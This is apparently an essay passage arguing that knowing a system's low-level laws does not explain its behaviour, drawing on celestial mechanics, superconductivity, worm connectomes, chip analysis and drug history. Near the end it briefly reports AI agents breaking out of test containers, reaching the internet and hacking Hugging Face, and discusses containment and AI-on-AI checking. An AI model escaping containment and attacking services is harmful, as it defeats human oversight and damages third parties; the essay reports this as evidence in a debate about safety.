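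Sundman's solution shows that solving a problem in principle may not let us compute the answer or understand the problem. Mathematicians have proved that the procedure works, but nobody can carry it out. Even if someone could, the result wouldn't explain much. Henkel points out that the form of the series gives no information about how three bodies behave, such as whether their orbits stay stable over very long times.

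Henri Poincaré proved that the sums astronomers used for the planets generally don't settle on an answer as one adds more terms. He defended them anyway because the early terms quickly give a very good approximation. Astronomers could use these sums but not the exact series, which is a good reason not to judge a method only by what it would achieve with unlimited time.

Lipton warns, however, that a slow calculation doesn't prove there is no fast one. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … needs about a million terms to get within a millionth of its final value, and 300 correct decimal places would take about 10^300 terms. But in 1735 Leonhard Euler showed that the sum is exactly π²/6, which a laptop can compute almost instantly. Perhaps someone will find a similar shortcut for Sundman's series. Lipton also notes that Bruns and Poincaré had ruled out only one kind of approach, and Sundman used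 another. Similarly, failing to explain neural networks with today's methods is weak evidence that no method will explain them.

### How far ahead anyone can forecast

Even a fast formula for three bodies would need accurate starting positions and speeds. Many such systems are *chaotic*, which *Gargantuan chaotic gravitational three-body systems II* (2023) defines to mean that any small disturbance grows exponentially.

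The solar system is also chaotic, though errors in predicting it grow slowly. Boekholt, Portegies Zwart and Valtonen (2020), in *Gargantuan chaotic gravitational three-body systems and their irreversibility to the Planck length*, say that a small error takes about five million years to grow by a factor of e, or about 2.7. At that rate, an error of one kilometre in a planet's position grows to about 22,000 kilometres in 50 million years, and to more than the distance from the Earth to the Sun in 100 million years. Measuring the position ten times more accurately would extend the forecast by less than 12 million years. Laskar (2012), in *Is the Solar System stable?*, puts the limit of accurate prediction at a few tens of millions of years, while Boekholt and colleagues put it at a few million. The limit depends partly on how large an error one accepts.

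Beyond that limit, astronomers run many simulations and count the outcomes. Laskar and Gastineau (2009), in *Existence of collisional trajectories of Mercury, Mars and Venus with the Earth*, did this for the next five billion years. *Earth-Venus smash-up possible in 3.5 billion years* (2009) reports that 25 of their 2,501 simulated futures ended with a severely disrupted solar system. In one of them, Mars passed within 794 kilometres of the Earth. Laskar and Gastineau then examined 201 slightly different continuations of that future. According to IMCCE, the Paris institute where Laskar works, Mars hit the Earth in 29 of them, Venus hit it in 18 and Mercury in one. The simulations included general relativity, which made little difference over short periods but led to very different orbits in the long run, so a correction of the kind that astronomers first noticed as 43 arcseconds a century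 can affect whether planets collide.

Some systems are far more sensitive than the solar system. Boekholt and colleagues simulated 1,212 arrangements of three equal masses that start at rest and fall towards one another. They ran each system forwards until one body escaped, then backwards to see whether it returned to its starting arrangement. Newton's equations work equally well in both directions, so with a perfect calculation every system would return. Half of the systems failed to return when calculated to about 16 digits, roughly the accuracy of ordinary computer arithmetic. Every ten or so extra digits roughly halved the share that failed.

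Boekholt and colleagues then applied this trend to three black holes, each with a million times the mass of the Sun and about a parsec (three light years) from the others. For up to 5% of such triples with zero angular momentum, even a calculation accurate to the Planck length could not recover the past. At that scale, about 10⁻³⁵ metres, physicists doubt that the ordinary idea of position still makes sense. The paper calls these systems fundamentally unpredictable. The figure is for a special case, since real triples usually have some rotation, and it comes from extending a trend found in much simpler systems. But if it is right, even the claim that the facts fix the outcome may not hold, because a body may not have a position to that many digits.

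Sensitivity also varies from one starting point to another. *Isles of regularity in a sea of chaos* (2024) reports regions of regular motion among the chaotic ones at every scale the researchers examined, including scales below the Planck length. A tiny disturbance makes no visible difference to a system that starts in a regular region.

### What a network's owner has and an astronomer lacks

Chaotic planetary orbits illustrate why knowing a law isn't enough, but measurement error is the wrong reason to doubt that people understand networks. Astronomers can only measure Mercury's position approximately, whereas anyone with a network's file can copy its weights exactly, because they are stored in a finite number of bits. The rounding that split the Feynman answers looks a little like chaos, but engineers could remove its effects, unlike those of measurement error, by fixing the order of the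 arithmetic.

Running the network is also fast. A chatbot answers in seconds, while Boekholt's simulations took about seven hours each on average and a month in the slowest case. Engineers can find out exactly what a model will answer by running it on the same input in advance. A forward pass is already a formula with a fixed number of simple operations, which Newton's successors never found for three bodies.

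So people who use gravity to show that a law doesn't reveal behaviour have to rely on questions that cover many cases at once, such as whether any prompt will make a chatbot give dangerous advice, rather than on chaos or the lack of a formula. The astronomers' method of simulating many futures and counting the outcomes carries over to these questions, and chatbot testers do much the same thing. Boekholt and colleagues offer some support for the method in their comparison of rough calculations with extremely precise ones. The two could give very different times for how long the same starting arrangement survived before breaking up, but the overall pattern of survival times was statistically indistinguishable.

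Counting works less well for chatbots. In Yuan and colleagues' tests of a small reasoning model, changes in hardware and batch size altered even the overall score. Rare failures are a bigger problem. A sample of 2,501 runs is enough to find something that happens 1% of the time, but it has about one chance in 400 of including something that happens once in a million runs. A popular chatbot may answer a million requests in very little time. Unlike planets, chatbots also have users who deliberately look for prompts that make them fail.

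The difficulty with networks more closely resembles an older problem about Jupiter and Saturn. Laskar describes how astronomers of the 17th and 18th centuries found Jupiter gradually getting ahead of its calculated position and Saturn falling behind. Edmond Halley added a correction to his tables without knowing the reason. Leonhard Euler won two prizes for his work on the problem, but concluded that both planets should change in the same direction, which contradicted the observations. Joseph-Louis Lagrange got the directions right in 1766, though his calculations were still wrong. Pierre-Simon Laplace then calculated that the effect of the two planets on each other was zero, and suggested that comets might be responsible.

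All three had the exact law, and chaos did not cause their mistakes. Laplace found the reason in 1785. Jupiter orbits the Sun five times in almost exactly the time Saturn takes to orbit it twice, about 59 years. The two planets therefore keep passing each other in nearly the same places, and their small pulls on each other add up for centuries before reversing, in a cycle of about 900 years.

This is a full explanation because it also shows what would change the result. If the ratio were further from five to two, the pulls would cancel sooner and the drift would be much smaller. The case gives optimists about networks some encouragement, since a short explanation existed even though some of the best mathematicians in history had missed it. But finding it took almost a century after Newton published the law, even though mathematicians knew from the start that the quantities that mattered were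 the masses, positions and speeds of a few bodies. Researchers who study a large language model first have to find out which quantities matter.

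## Sciences that knew the parts, or had the machine, before the explanation

People arguing about neural networks cite superconductors and steam engines as well as astronomy. Physicists had the laws that govern superconductors for decades before they could explain how superconductors behave. Engineers built steam engines long before anyone had a theory of heat. Optimists like these stories because they end with an explanation. Whether they are good precedents for neural networks depends on what people were missing in each case.

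### Metals without resistance

In 1911 the Dutch physicist Heike Kamerlingh Onnes cooled mercury to about four degrees above absolute zero and found that its electrical resistance vanished. The physics of the time couldn't explain this. By the late 1920s physicists had quantum mechanics, which supplies the equation that the electrons and atoms in a metal obey, but it took them another thirty years to explain superconductivity. Niels Bohr, Werner Heisenberg and Richard Feynman all tried and failed before John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer succeeded in 1957.

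In their explanation, an electron moving through the metal pulls the positively charged atoms slightly towards it. The atoms are heavy and slow, so the extra positive charge is still there after the electron has left, and it attracts a second electron. At low temperatures this weak attraction joins electrons into pairs, and all the pairs share a single state. Resistance normally comes from individual electrons bouncing off vibrations and impurities. In the shared state, knocking one electron off course means breaking a pair, and a cold metal doesn't have enough energy to do that.

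If this explanation is right, the mass of the atoms should matter. Heavier atoms vibrate more slowly, and in the simplest version of the theory the temperature at which resistance vanishes is inversely proportional to the square root of their mass. Mercury with an average atomic mass of 199.5 becomes superconducting at 4.185 degrees above absolute zero. For a sample with an average mass of 203.4, the rule gives 4.185 × √(199.5/203.4) = 4.145, and the measured value is 4.146. Experimenters had discovered this effect in 1950, which helped theorists realise that the vibrations were important.

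The explanation of superconductivity is a close precedent for neural networks. Physicists had the low-level law, but they also needed the idea that electrons form pairs, which nobody could see from the equation for a single electron. The precedent is encouraging because this one idea explained superconductivity in many different metals.

In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller discovered superconductivity in a copper compound at about 30 degrees above absolute zero, and some related compounds superconduct at more than 77 degrees above it. Physicists agree that electrons pair up in these materials too, but forty years later they still dispute what holds the pairs together.

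### More is different

The physicist Philip Anderson drew a general lesson from cases like these in his 1972 *Science* essay "More Is Different". He accepted that everything obeys a few fundamental laws, but denied that anyone could reconstruct the rest of science from them. In his view, large collections of parts behave in ways that require new concepts, and finding those concepts is as hard and as fundamental as finding the laws.

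One of his examples is ammonia, a molecule shaped like a pyramid with a nitrogen atom at the top and three hydrogen atoms at the base. The nitrogen flips through the base and back about 30 billion times a second, so it spends equal time on each side, as the symmetrical equations would lead a physicist to expect. A molecule of the same shape and twice the weight flips about a tenth as often. A sugar molecule, with around 40 atoms, doesn't flip at all. It comes in a left-handed and a right-handed form, and living things make only one of them. The equations are the same for left and right, so someone who knew only the equations would have little reason to sort molecules by their handedness.

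As with Putnam's peg, a large enough computer could simulate the sugar molecule from the equations, but the person running the simulation would still have to think to ask about handedness. Anderson argues from examples, though, so his essay can't show that every large system has a useful set of higher-level concepts.

### A worm with a wiring diagram

In 1986 John White and three colleagues published the wiring diagram of the nervous system of *C. elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons. People often cite it as proof that knowing all the parts isn't enough, because nobody can predict from the diagram what a particular worm will do next.

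However, *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2011) points out that the original diagram had a major gap in the connections of the worm's ventral nerve cord. Earlier attempts to assemble the whole diagram had assumed, without good reason, that some neurons were typical of others. The paper describes a wiring diagram as probably necessary for understanding a nervous system, but perhaps not sufficient.

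Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, tested how much the wiring reveals. They used light to activate neurons one at a time in 113 worms and recorded how the other neurons in the head responded. They measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 of those pairs, the second neuron responded reliably enough to pass a strict statistical test.

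They then simulated the same experiment using the wiring diagram. Pairs of neurons with a strong predicted response tended to respond more strongly in the real worms. But across all pairs, the predicted strengths were less accurate than guessing the average response every time. Even when they adjusted the strength of every connection to fit their measurements, the agreement remained poor.

One reason is that neurons also release chemicals that drift to cells they have no connection with. A neuron called RID has only a few weak outgoing connections, but many neurons responded when the researchers activated it, including three types that should not have responded according to the wiring. In mutant worms that can't release chemicals this way, those three types responded weakly or not at all.

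The measurements predicted the worm's spontaneous brain activity better than the wiring did, but they are still far from a complete account. For most pairs, the second neuron responded only on some trials, and the response sometimes changed from excitation to inhibition. The worms were also immobilised, and their genetic modifications made them crawl at less than a quarter of normal speed when free. More recent work has concentrated on smaller groups of neurons. For example, *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) models a core set involved in moving forwards and backwards, and compares the model's responses with Randi and colleagues' map.

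The worm is a weaker precedent for neural networks than it first appears, because biologists were missing part of the low-level description. The wiring diagram leaves out how strong many connections are, whether they excite or inhibit, and every signal that travels outside these connections. A neural network's file includes the strength and sign of every connection, and no signals travel outside them.

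### A games console as a laboratory animal

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) studied a system whose parts and connections were already known, the MOS 6502 processor. The Apple I and the Commodore 64 used this processor, and an Atari games console used a nearly identical version. Another team had dissolved the casing of several chips in hot acid, photographed the silicon through a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors were connected. The resulting simulator gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second.

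Jonas and Kording ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall on the simulated chip and analysed the data with standard neuroscience methods. They could check the results because engineers already know how the chip works. It reads an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, then reads the next one. To add two numbers, the chip sends them to an arithmetic unit. This unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors.

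| Method | Finding | Why it fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Sort the transistors by how they are connected | Several types, including some that store a state and some that invert a signal | The chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the groups don't reveal how it computes |
| Disable one transistor at a time | 186 transistors that only one of the games needs | They belong to general-purpose circuits such as adders |
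| Compare each transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors that seem tuned to brightness | The examples they examined have no direct role in setting it |
| Look for correlations among 64 transistors | Weak between pairs but strong across the group, as in brains | Very simple interactions produce the same pattern |
| Average the activity in each region of the chip | Rhythms that differ between regions | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
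| Test whether one region's past activity helps predict another's | Some real influences, such as registers on the accumulator | It also missed a real influence in the opposite direction |
| Summarise all the activity with six patterns | Patterns that follow the clock and the switch between reading and writing | This reveals little about how the chip processes information |

Jonas and Kording's experiment on disabling transistors shows how a correct result can mislead. They forced each transistor permanently on and checked whether each of three games still drew its first frame. This made no difference for 1,565 transistors, while 1,560 were necessary for all three games, 200 for two of them and 186 for just one. Calling some of the 186 "Donkey Kong transistors" would be a mistake, because the chip has no parts for Donkey Kong. A transistor in an adder may matter for one game and not another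 because the games use the adder differently, and a fourth game would probably produce a different list.

The researchers had perfect data about a system with a fairly short explanation, but these methods didn't find it. This gives some support to each side in the argument about neural networks, because complete data wasn't enough, but an explanation did exist.

Jonas and Kording acknowledge that brains differ from processors in many ways and that they applied the methods naively. They also recorded the chip only while the games were starting up. They suggest it would have helped, among other things, to make the chip repeat a single operation or to know in advance that processors contain adders. People who study neural networks can already do much of this. Nanda and colleagues trained their network on a single operation and knew enough mathematics to recognise the waves they found in it.

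One difference favours the pessimists. A small team designed the 6502 over a few years, using modules they could understand themselves, but training doesn't have to build a neural network from parts that people can understand.

### Machines that came before their theory

In a 2017 award speech, the machine learning researcher Ali Rahimi compared his field to alchemy because it relied on methods nobody really understood. Yann LeCun, one of the founders of modern deep learning, replied in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS* that inventions have almost always come before the theory. His examples include the telescope, the steam engine, the aeroplane and the computer. He thinks the reason is that theorists prefer simple phenomena and take up a complicated one only when it has practical importance. He compared Rahimi's complaint to criticising James Watt, who improved the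 steam engine, for not being Sadi Carnot, who founded its theory.

In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi answered that the problem was teaching rather than theory. He wanted simple experiments and simple theorems that would let people share what they had learned, because the field looked like magic to newcomers.

LeCun is right about the order of events. Thomas Newcomen built a working steam engine in 1712, Carnot published his theory in 1824, and physicists stated the laws of thermodynamics clearly only around 1850. One result was that any heat engine that takes in heat at temperature T₁ and releases it at a lower temperature T₂, both measured from absolute zero, can turn at most 1 − T₂/T₁ of the heat into work. With steam at 100 °C and a condenser at 30 °C, the limit is 1 − 303/373, or about 19%. Engineers before Carnot could improve their engines, but they couldn't have known how much improvement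 was possible.

Newcomen knew what each part of his engine was for. Steam filled the cylinder, a spray of cold water condensed it, and atmospheric pressure pushed the piston down. He had no general law for engines, but he could explain how his own worked. Engineers who train neural networks often have neither a general law nor an explanation of the particular network they trained. The steam engine is therefore a good precedent for their ignorance about training, but not for their ignorance about what a trained network is doing.

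Aspirin is a better precedent for using something without knowing how it works. Bayer began selling it in 1899, but only in 1971 did the pharmacologist John Vane show that it stops the body from making prostaglandins, substances that contribute to pain, fever and swelling. Until then, doctors relied on evidence that it worked.

Vane's discovery also helped explain why a drug that blocks prostaglandins throughout the body can cause stomach bleeding, since prostaglandins protect the stomach lining. Biologists later found that the body makes prostaglandins with two similar enzymes, one more important in the stomach and the other in inflammation, and drug companies developed painkillers that mainly blocked the second. One of these, Vioxx, was easier on the stomach, but its maker withdrew it in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. The explanation based on the two enzymes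 was correct and useful, but it left out this risk.

### Intellectual debt

In 2019 Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, used the term *intellectual debt* for this practice of using an answer without knowing why it is right and leaving the explanation for later. The name comes from "technical debt", programmers' term for shortcuts they will have to fix eventually.

Zittrain doesn't think people should always avoid this debt, since refusing to use aspirin until 1971 would have caused a lot of unnecessary pain. He worries that machine learning produces unexplained answers in so many areas at once that nobody can keep track of them. People who don't know why an answer is right have trouble telling when it will be wrong. The problem grows when one system's output becomes another's input.

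One of his examples involves two booksellers on Amazon who used automatic pricing in 2011. One program set its price at 0.9983 times the other seller's, while the other set its price at about 1.27 times the first seller's. Each round therefore raised both prices by about 27%, and a textbook about flies ended up on sale for more than $23 million. Each rule was easy to understand, but together they caused the problem. Such a problem would be harder to notice in advance or trace afterwards if nobody could explain the individual systems.

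The word "debt" suggests that the missing explanation can eventually be found. That was reasonable for aspirin, because the drug stayed the same for seventy years while biologists learned more about the body. Companies replace language models much faster. GPT-2 XL came out in 2019, and hardly anyone still used it as a chatbot when Cammarata sampled 500 of its neurons in 2026. If some networks have no explanation short enough for a person to follow, the debt on those is permanent.

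### Whether this ignorance is unprecedented

Amodei claims that people's lack of understanding of AI is essentially unprecedented in the history of technology. Taken literally, this is too strong. Doctors prescribed aspirin for seventy years without knowing how it worked, and brewers made beer for thousands of years without knowing that yeast was alive. He concedes part of this in a footnote, where he lists other natural and artificial systems that people understand in principle but not in detail, including economies and cellular automata.

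There is a better case for the narrower claim that, with a language model, the unexplained thing is the product itself. Chemists knew the structure of the aspirin molecule but couldn't explain its effect on the human body, which nobody had built. A company that makes a language model built it on purpose, can inspect every part of it and can repeat any experiment on it, but still can't say what most of the parts contribute to an answer. People also made the economy, but nobody can read its complete state from a file, as the company can with its model.

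Even the narrower claim has at least one small counterexample. In the 1990s Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, used artificial evolution to design a circuit that distinguished two audio tones. A computer generated random designs for a reprogrammable chip, kept the best and altered them over thousands of generations. The final circuit used fewer than a hundred of the chip's cells. Some of them had no wired path to the output, but the circuit worked less well when Thompson disabled them. Presumably they influenced their neighbours through some physical side effect that a human designer would have avoided.

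Before large language models existed, engineers had already built devices they couldn't fully explain. The scale seems new. Thompson's circuit distinguished two tones in a laboratory, while companies sell language models to hundreds of millions of people for almost any task involving text.

### What a theory of deep learning would predict

Steam engines led to thermodynamics, and neural networks may also lead to a theory. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) uses five groups of evidence to argue that one is already emerging, and proposes calling it *learning mechanics*. The paper says that researchers can already measure everything about training, so the main obstacle is complexity rather than opacity.

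Researchers can work out exactly how some simplified networks learn. One such network multiplies its input by one weight, a, and then by another, b, and has to learn to multiply by s. If the two weights start equal and training takes very small steps, their product u changes at the rate 2u(s − u). Learning is slow while u is tiny, then fast, then slow again as u approaches s. Starting from u = 0.001, the network gets halfway to its target after 3.5 units of time if s is 1, and after 1.3 units if s is 3. Larger networks of this kind, under suitable starting conditions, learn each pattern in their data along a similar curve, with the strongest patterns first. Ordinary networks also often learn simple functions before complicated ones.

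Some calculations become easier when a network is infinitely wide, just as the laws of gases become simple for an enormous number of molecules. These calculations revealed two styles of learning. In one, each weight barely moves, but the small changes add up to a large change in the output. In the other, the weights change a lot and the network develops new features. Both styles also appear in a network with only 200 hidden units, where multiplying the output by 30 produces the first and multiplying it by 0.1 produces the second.

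One simple law of training concerns the step size, η. Suppose the loss near its lowest point is ½λw², where w is a weight's distance from its best value and λ, the sharpness, measures how sharply the loss curves. Each step multiplies w by 1 − ηλ. If η is 0.1 and λ is 19, the factor is −0.9, so w swings from side to side but shrinks. If λ is 21, the factor is −1.1 and the swings grow. The swings grow whenever λ is above 2/η, which is 20 here. When researchers train real networks on all the examples at once, the sharpness typically rises to about 2/η and then stays there. Theorists have partly explained why. The growing swings push the weights towards flatter regions, which brings the sharpness back down.

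Engineers have to choose the step size and many other settings before training a network. The best step size normally changes with the network's width. Theorists found a way to rescale a network so that the best step size stays almost the same as the width changes, which lets engineers find it on a small, cheap model and use it on a large one.

Different networks often learn similar things. For example, image generators with different designs can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. If many systems behave alike, the reason probably doesn't depend on the details of any one of them. But how similar two networks look inside depends on how researchers measure similarity.

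These results are mostly about training in general, and Simon and colleagues say that learning mechanics shouldn't try to describe everything. It would predict averages and other broad statistics, such as how quickly the loss falls, but would not explain why a particular model turned down a particular loan application. They expect it to be too low-level to answer questions about meaning. They compare it to physics, mechanistic interpretability to biology, and the study of networks' overall behaviour to psychology. Thermodynamics has the same limitation, since it gives the maximum efficiency of a steam engine but doesn't explain why a particular engine has started to rattle.

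So even if the theory arrives, it will mainly help people understand the training recipe, which Lillicrap and Kording already consider the better-understood part. But Simon and colleagues write that people discovered today's training methods largely by trial and error, and that theory plays little role in everyday practice.

### Objections to the forecast

One of several objections Simon and colleagues answer is that capable people have looked for a theory for decades without finding it. They reply that the most successful networks are recent, that many more researchers now work on the problem, and that major sciences usually took several decades to develop. The point about new networks is the strongest, because theorists now have regularities to explain that nobody had seen before. Having more researchers improves the chance of finding a theory if one exists, but it isn't evidence that one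 does.

Another objection is that the networks theorists understand are far simpler than language models. Simon and colleagues accept this and expect that progressing from those networks to language models will take a long time. For now, they point to partial results that engineers can already use, such as the method for choosing step sizes.

A third objection is that the explanation lies in the data, so a theory of training would miss it. The reply is that people need both a theory of data and a theory of learning. In *Thoughts on learning mechanics* (2026), a sympathetic response, a researcher in the area admits to not having found a satisfying theory of data yet. The researcher also doubts a popular explanation that networks do well on new examples because training leads them to flat regions of the loss. Flatness may just accompany a deeper property that nobody has identified. The researcher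 is still optimistic about a theory, because deep learning researchers start with the lowest-level laws and exact records of the weights, whereas physicists usually find special cases first and the underlying law later.

Each time engineers double the size of a model, its loss falls by a roughly constant proportion, provided they also have enough data and computing power. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows why, and that no theory can reliably predict the proportion for realistic models in advance. Predicting it would be a good test of any theory because it depends on the data, the design of the network and the training method.

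### The sciences that stalled

Lists like LeCun's are a biased sample because they leave out inventions that never got a theory. This makes it seem almost inevitable that a theory will follow an invention. People remember the steam engine as the machine that came before thermodynamics because thermodynamics eventually arrived.

A fairer test is to start with things that worked but had no explanation, and see how many were later explained. Doctors were using both aspirin and paracetamol by 1900. Researchers explained aspirin's main effects in 1971 but still disagree about how paracetamol relieves pain. Surgeons have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s, and scientists still cannot fully explain how these drugs make people unconscious.

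Some promising theories also turn out to be wrong. In 1867 the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed that atoms were knotted rings in an invisible fluid. The idea produced beautiful mathematics and occupied some very good physicists for about twenty years, but atoms are nothing like that. Elegant results about simplified networks could likewise prove wrong about real ones, but researchers can test them on real networks quickly and cheaply.

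Turbulence may be the most realistic precedent. Physicists have had the equations for the flow of ordinary fluids since the 1840s, but still have no general theory of the swirling motion these equations describe. They do have useful partial results, such as the Reynolds number, which Simon and colleagues mention. It is the fluid's density times its speed times the width of the pipe, divided by the fluid's viscosity. In a typical pipe, the flow is smooth when this number is below about 2,000 and usually turbulent above about 4,000. For water moving at one metre per second through a pipe two centimetres wide, it is about 20,000, so an engineer can be confident that the flow will be turbulent and choose a suitable pump without knowing where any particular swirl will go.

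## What does not follow from "it is just mathematics"

People who say that AI is just mathematics often draw conclusions from this about what it can do, whether it is safe, or who is to blame when it causes harm. Each conclusion needs a further premise, which they usually leave out.

| Conclusion | Stated premise | Missing step |
|---|---|---|
| It can't reason | The network only multiplies, adds and applies simple functions | Nothing built from such steps can reason |
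| It won't do anything unexpected | The arithmetic fixes every output | Somebody has worked out the outputs for the inputs it will meet |
| Its makers intended whatever it does | Software follows its program | The people who wrote the training code chose the behaviour |

### Whether something that multiplies matrices can reason

TechCentral.ie's *AI doom threats obscure the reality of our hacky computer systems* claims that language models can't reason and that what they do is "brute force computation, not thinking". The more careful *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) grants that a model makes an inference when it picks the next word, but calls the inference purely statistical.

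In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) call the bad version of this argument the *redescription fallacy*. It is the mistake of arguing that a system can't have some mental capacity simply because a less abstract description of the system is also true. A piano is a collection of hammers striking strings, but it can still produce harmony. A brain is a collection of firing neurons, but it can still think. Everything that happens inside a yeast cell is chemistry, and yeast still grows and reproduces.

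We can't tell whether a network has memorised its answers or works them out just from knowing that it multiplies matrices. The network that adds modulo 113 multiplied matrices both when it had only memorised its examples and later, when it used waves to work out the answers.

Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) argue in *Deflating Deflationism* that describing a network as doing mathematics may not compete with describing it as reasoning. Most people accept that someone's neurons and someone's reasons can both explain the same decision. Anyone who thinks matrix multiplication rules out reasoning has to explain why neurons don't rule it out in people. Saying that a network "only predicts the next word" doesn't rule out reasoning either. A network could predict the word after "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" by working through the logic, though it could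 also get it right from memory.

We can't tell from good answers alone which of these a network is doing. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, now known as Blockhead, whose builders had stored a sensible reply to everything a questioner might say. It would pass any conversational test, but most philosophers deny that it would be intelligent. Millière and Buckner suggest starting by assuming that a language model is a Blockhead, then checking whether the evidence, including evidence about the model's internal workings, refutes that assumption.

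Failures need the same careful interpretation. In an old riddle, a father dies in a car crash and the surgeon says of the injured boy, "That boy is my son." The surgeon is the boy's mother. Grzankowski and colleagues report that language models still gave this answer when the riddle said that the mother had died in the crash, which looks like recall of the original riddle. But people often answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although the Ark was Noah's, and we don't conclude that people can't reason. Models have also miscounted the letter r in "strawberry", probably because they received the word as a few chunks, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", instead of as letters.

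### Limits that do follow from how a network is built

The best reply to Millière and Buckner is that some low-level facts do limit what a system can do. A piano with three strings can't play a chord of four notes, and a single unit can't compute "exclusive or". But Millière and Buckner accept such an argument if it comes with evidence that the system is inherently incapable of the task.

For transformers, theorists have evidence of this kind. Suppose five boxes hold five different objects, a text lists swaps between pairs of boxes, and the task is to work out where each object ends up. One way is to combine neighbouring swaps into a single rearrangement, then combine those rearrangements in pairs, and so on. A list of 1,000 swaps takes about 10 rounds, and a list of a million takes about 20. But a transformer has the same number of layers however long the text is. According to *Olmo Hybrid*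 (2026), no transformer of fixed depth can track the objects through lists of every length. This result assumes a standard but unproven conjecture, which implies here that no method can solve the task in a fixed number of rounds.

The limit applies to a single forward pass. When a model writes out intermediate results, known as a *chain of thought*, each one becomes part of the input to the next pass. The model can then write down the boxes' contents after every swap, and each step is easy. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026) cites a proof that a transformer of fixed depth can use T written steps to imitate any circuit with T logic gates. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) reports that idealised transformers with no limit on these steps can compute anything a computer can.

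These theorems guarantee that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) describes 2021 tests of Codex, an early code-writing model. The problems chained together simple operations on text, and each additional operation cut the success rate by a factor of two to three.

So there is a sound argument that the way a network is built prevents it from doing something, but the argument depends on the number of layers, not on the use of matrices. The transformer multiplies matrices whether or not it writes down its steps, but it can follow a list of any length only when it writes them down. The argument also doesn't support the general claim that language models can't reason.

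### Whether determined means safe

Even if AI has no motives, that rules out only one possible cause of harm. AIwire's *‘AI Will Save the World’ Says Marc Andreessen* (2023) reports that Andreessen, a venture capitalist, described AI in a 2023 essay as "math – code – computers, built by people" and dismissed as superstition the idea that it could develop motives and try to kill us. Wladawsky-Berger (2023), discussing the same essay, compares this idea to a toaster deciding to burn a house down, but toasters can start fires without deciding to.

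The Otago Daily Times article *Is it possible that AI could outsmart humans?* claims that an AI system can't do anything its programmers didn't intend, because it is just a computer program. But even simple programs can do things nobody intended. For example, pricing programs used by two booksellers on Amazon raised the price of a book about flies to $23 million.

The claim fits an older kind of AI better. The Los Angeles Times' *Can AI bots become conscious?* (2026) describes Cyc, a system built on a database of more than 1.4 million assertions. Its creator, Doug Lenat, said his team had told Cyc that killing is worse than lying. Nobody can point to such a statement among the weights of a trained network.

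Ordinary arithmetic produced every step of a hack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. *Microsoft AI chief warns against teaching AI systems to act humanlike* (Metz, 2026) reports that the agents broke out of their containers during a cybersecurity test, reached the internet and hacked the online service Hugging Face.

To complete the argument, somebody would have to work out what the system will do with the inputs it will receive. Engineers cannot check every possible input to a large model, so they test a sample. If a system fails on a fraction p of requests, the chance that it passes all n random tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 3 in 10,000, the system has about a 5% chance of passing 10,000 tests. If it passes all 10,000, engineers can therefore be fairly confident that its failure rate is below 3 in 10,000. But a service that receives a million requests a day could still fail nearly 300 times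 a day.

This calculation also assumes that real requests resemble the tests. The two small networks for "exclusive or" passed the same tests but disagreed on a new input, although each network's weights determined its answer.

"It is just matrix multiplication" doesn't help explain a particular output because it fits every possible output. A model multiplies matrices whether it explains how to make a poison or refuses to. Grzankowski and colleagues object to such explanations in general because people apply them after the fact and can't use them to predict what a model will do.

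At the American Museum of Natural History's *2026 Isaac Asimov Memorial Debate*, the statistician Cindy Rush said she was less worried, at least in the short term, because "it's still math at the bottom", according to *Slop Machines*, a blog post about the event. She also said that people find it hard to interpret the model's reasoning even though they can write down the mathematics, which weakens her reassurance considerably.

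The post replies that if AI were just mathematics, people could prove what it will do and wouldn't need to control it with other AI systems, as former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt had proposed doing at the debate. Like the people it criticises, the post wrongly assumes that people can work out anything that is just mathematics. The hash function SHA-256 is also just mathematics, but nobody can work out which file produces a given string.

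### Trusting a system without explaining it

People don't have to explain a system fully before they can reasonably trust it. Doctors were right to prescribe aspirin before researchers discovered its mechanism in 1971. In the comments on *Most People Don't Realize We Have No Idea How Our AIs Work*, one commenter points out that nobody can reduce the weather or the gases inside a jet engine to a few labelled causes either, but says they are still comfortable flying. Engineers can't steer rocket exhaust once it is burning, but they can change the rocket. They can also change a model's behaviour quite predictably through its training data, even though they can't read its weights. For example, the commenter says that every language model good at chess had a lot of chess in its training data.

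Engineers also leave safety margins. If a cable breaks at ten tonnes, a crane can safely use it to lift two, even if nobody knows which strand would snap first. A successful test at eight tonnes is good evidence about every lighter load, because a heavier load always strains the cable more. Prompts can't be ranked by difficulty in this way, so a chatbot may handle a thousand devious requests safely and fail on one that looks harmless.

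Limiting what a chatbot can do gives a more reliable margin. Suppose a company lets its chatbot issue at most 100 refunds a day, each of up to £20. The company can't lose more than £2,000 a day in these refunds, whatever the chatbot's weights are. To be sure of this, its engineers have to understand the payment software but not the network.

Another commenter on the same post argued that a drug can't harm people who don't take it, so we know roughly how far the danger extends, but this may not hold for an AI that is smarter than its users. The July break-in gives this worry some support, because the containers were supposed to limit what the agents could reach. Such limits depend on the software that enforces them, so engineers need to test that software too.

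A second AI system that checks the first, as Schmidt suggested, may also help. If each misses one dangerous output in 100 and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss one in 10,000. If the two were trained on similar text, they may miss the same outputs, in which case the second check adds little.

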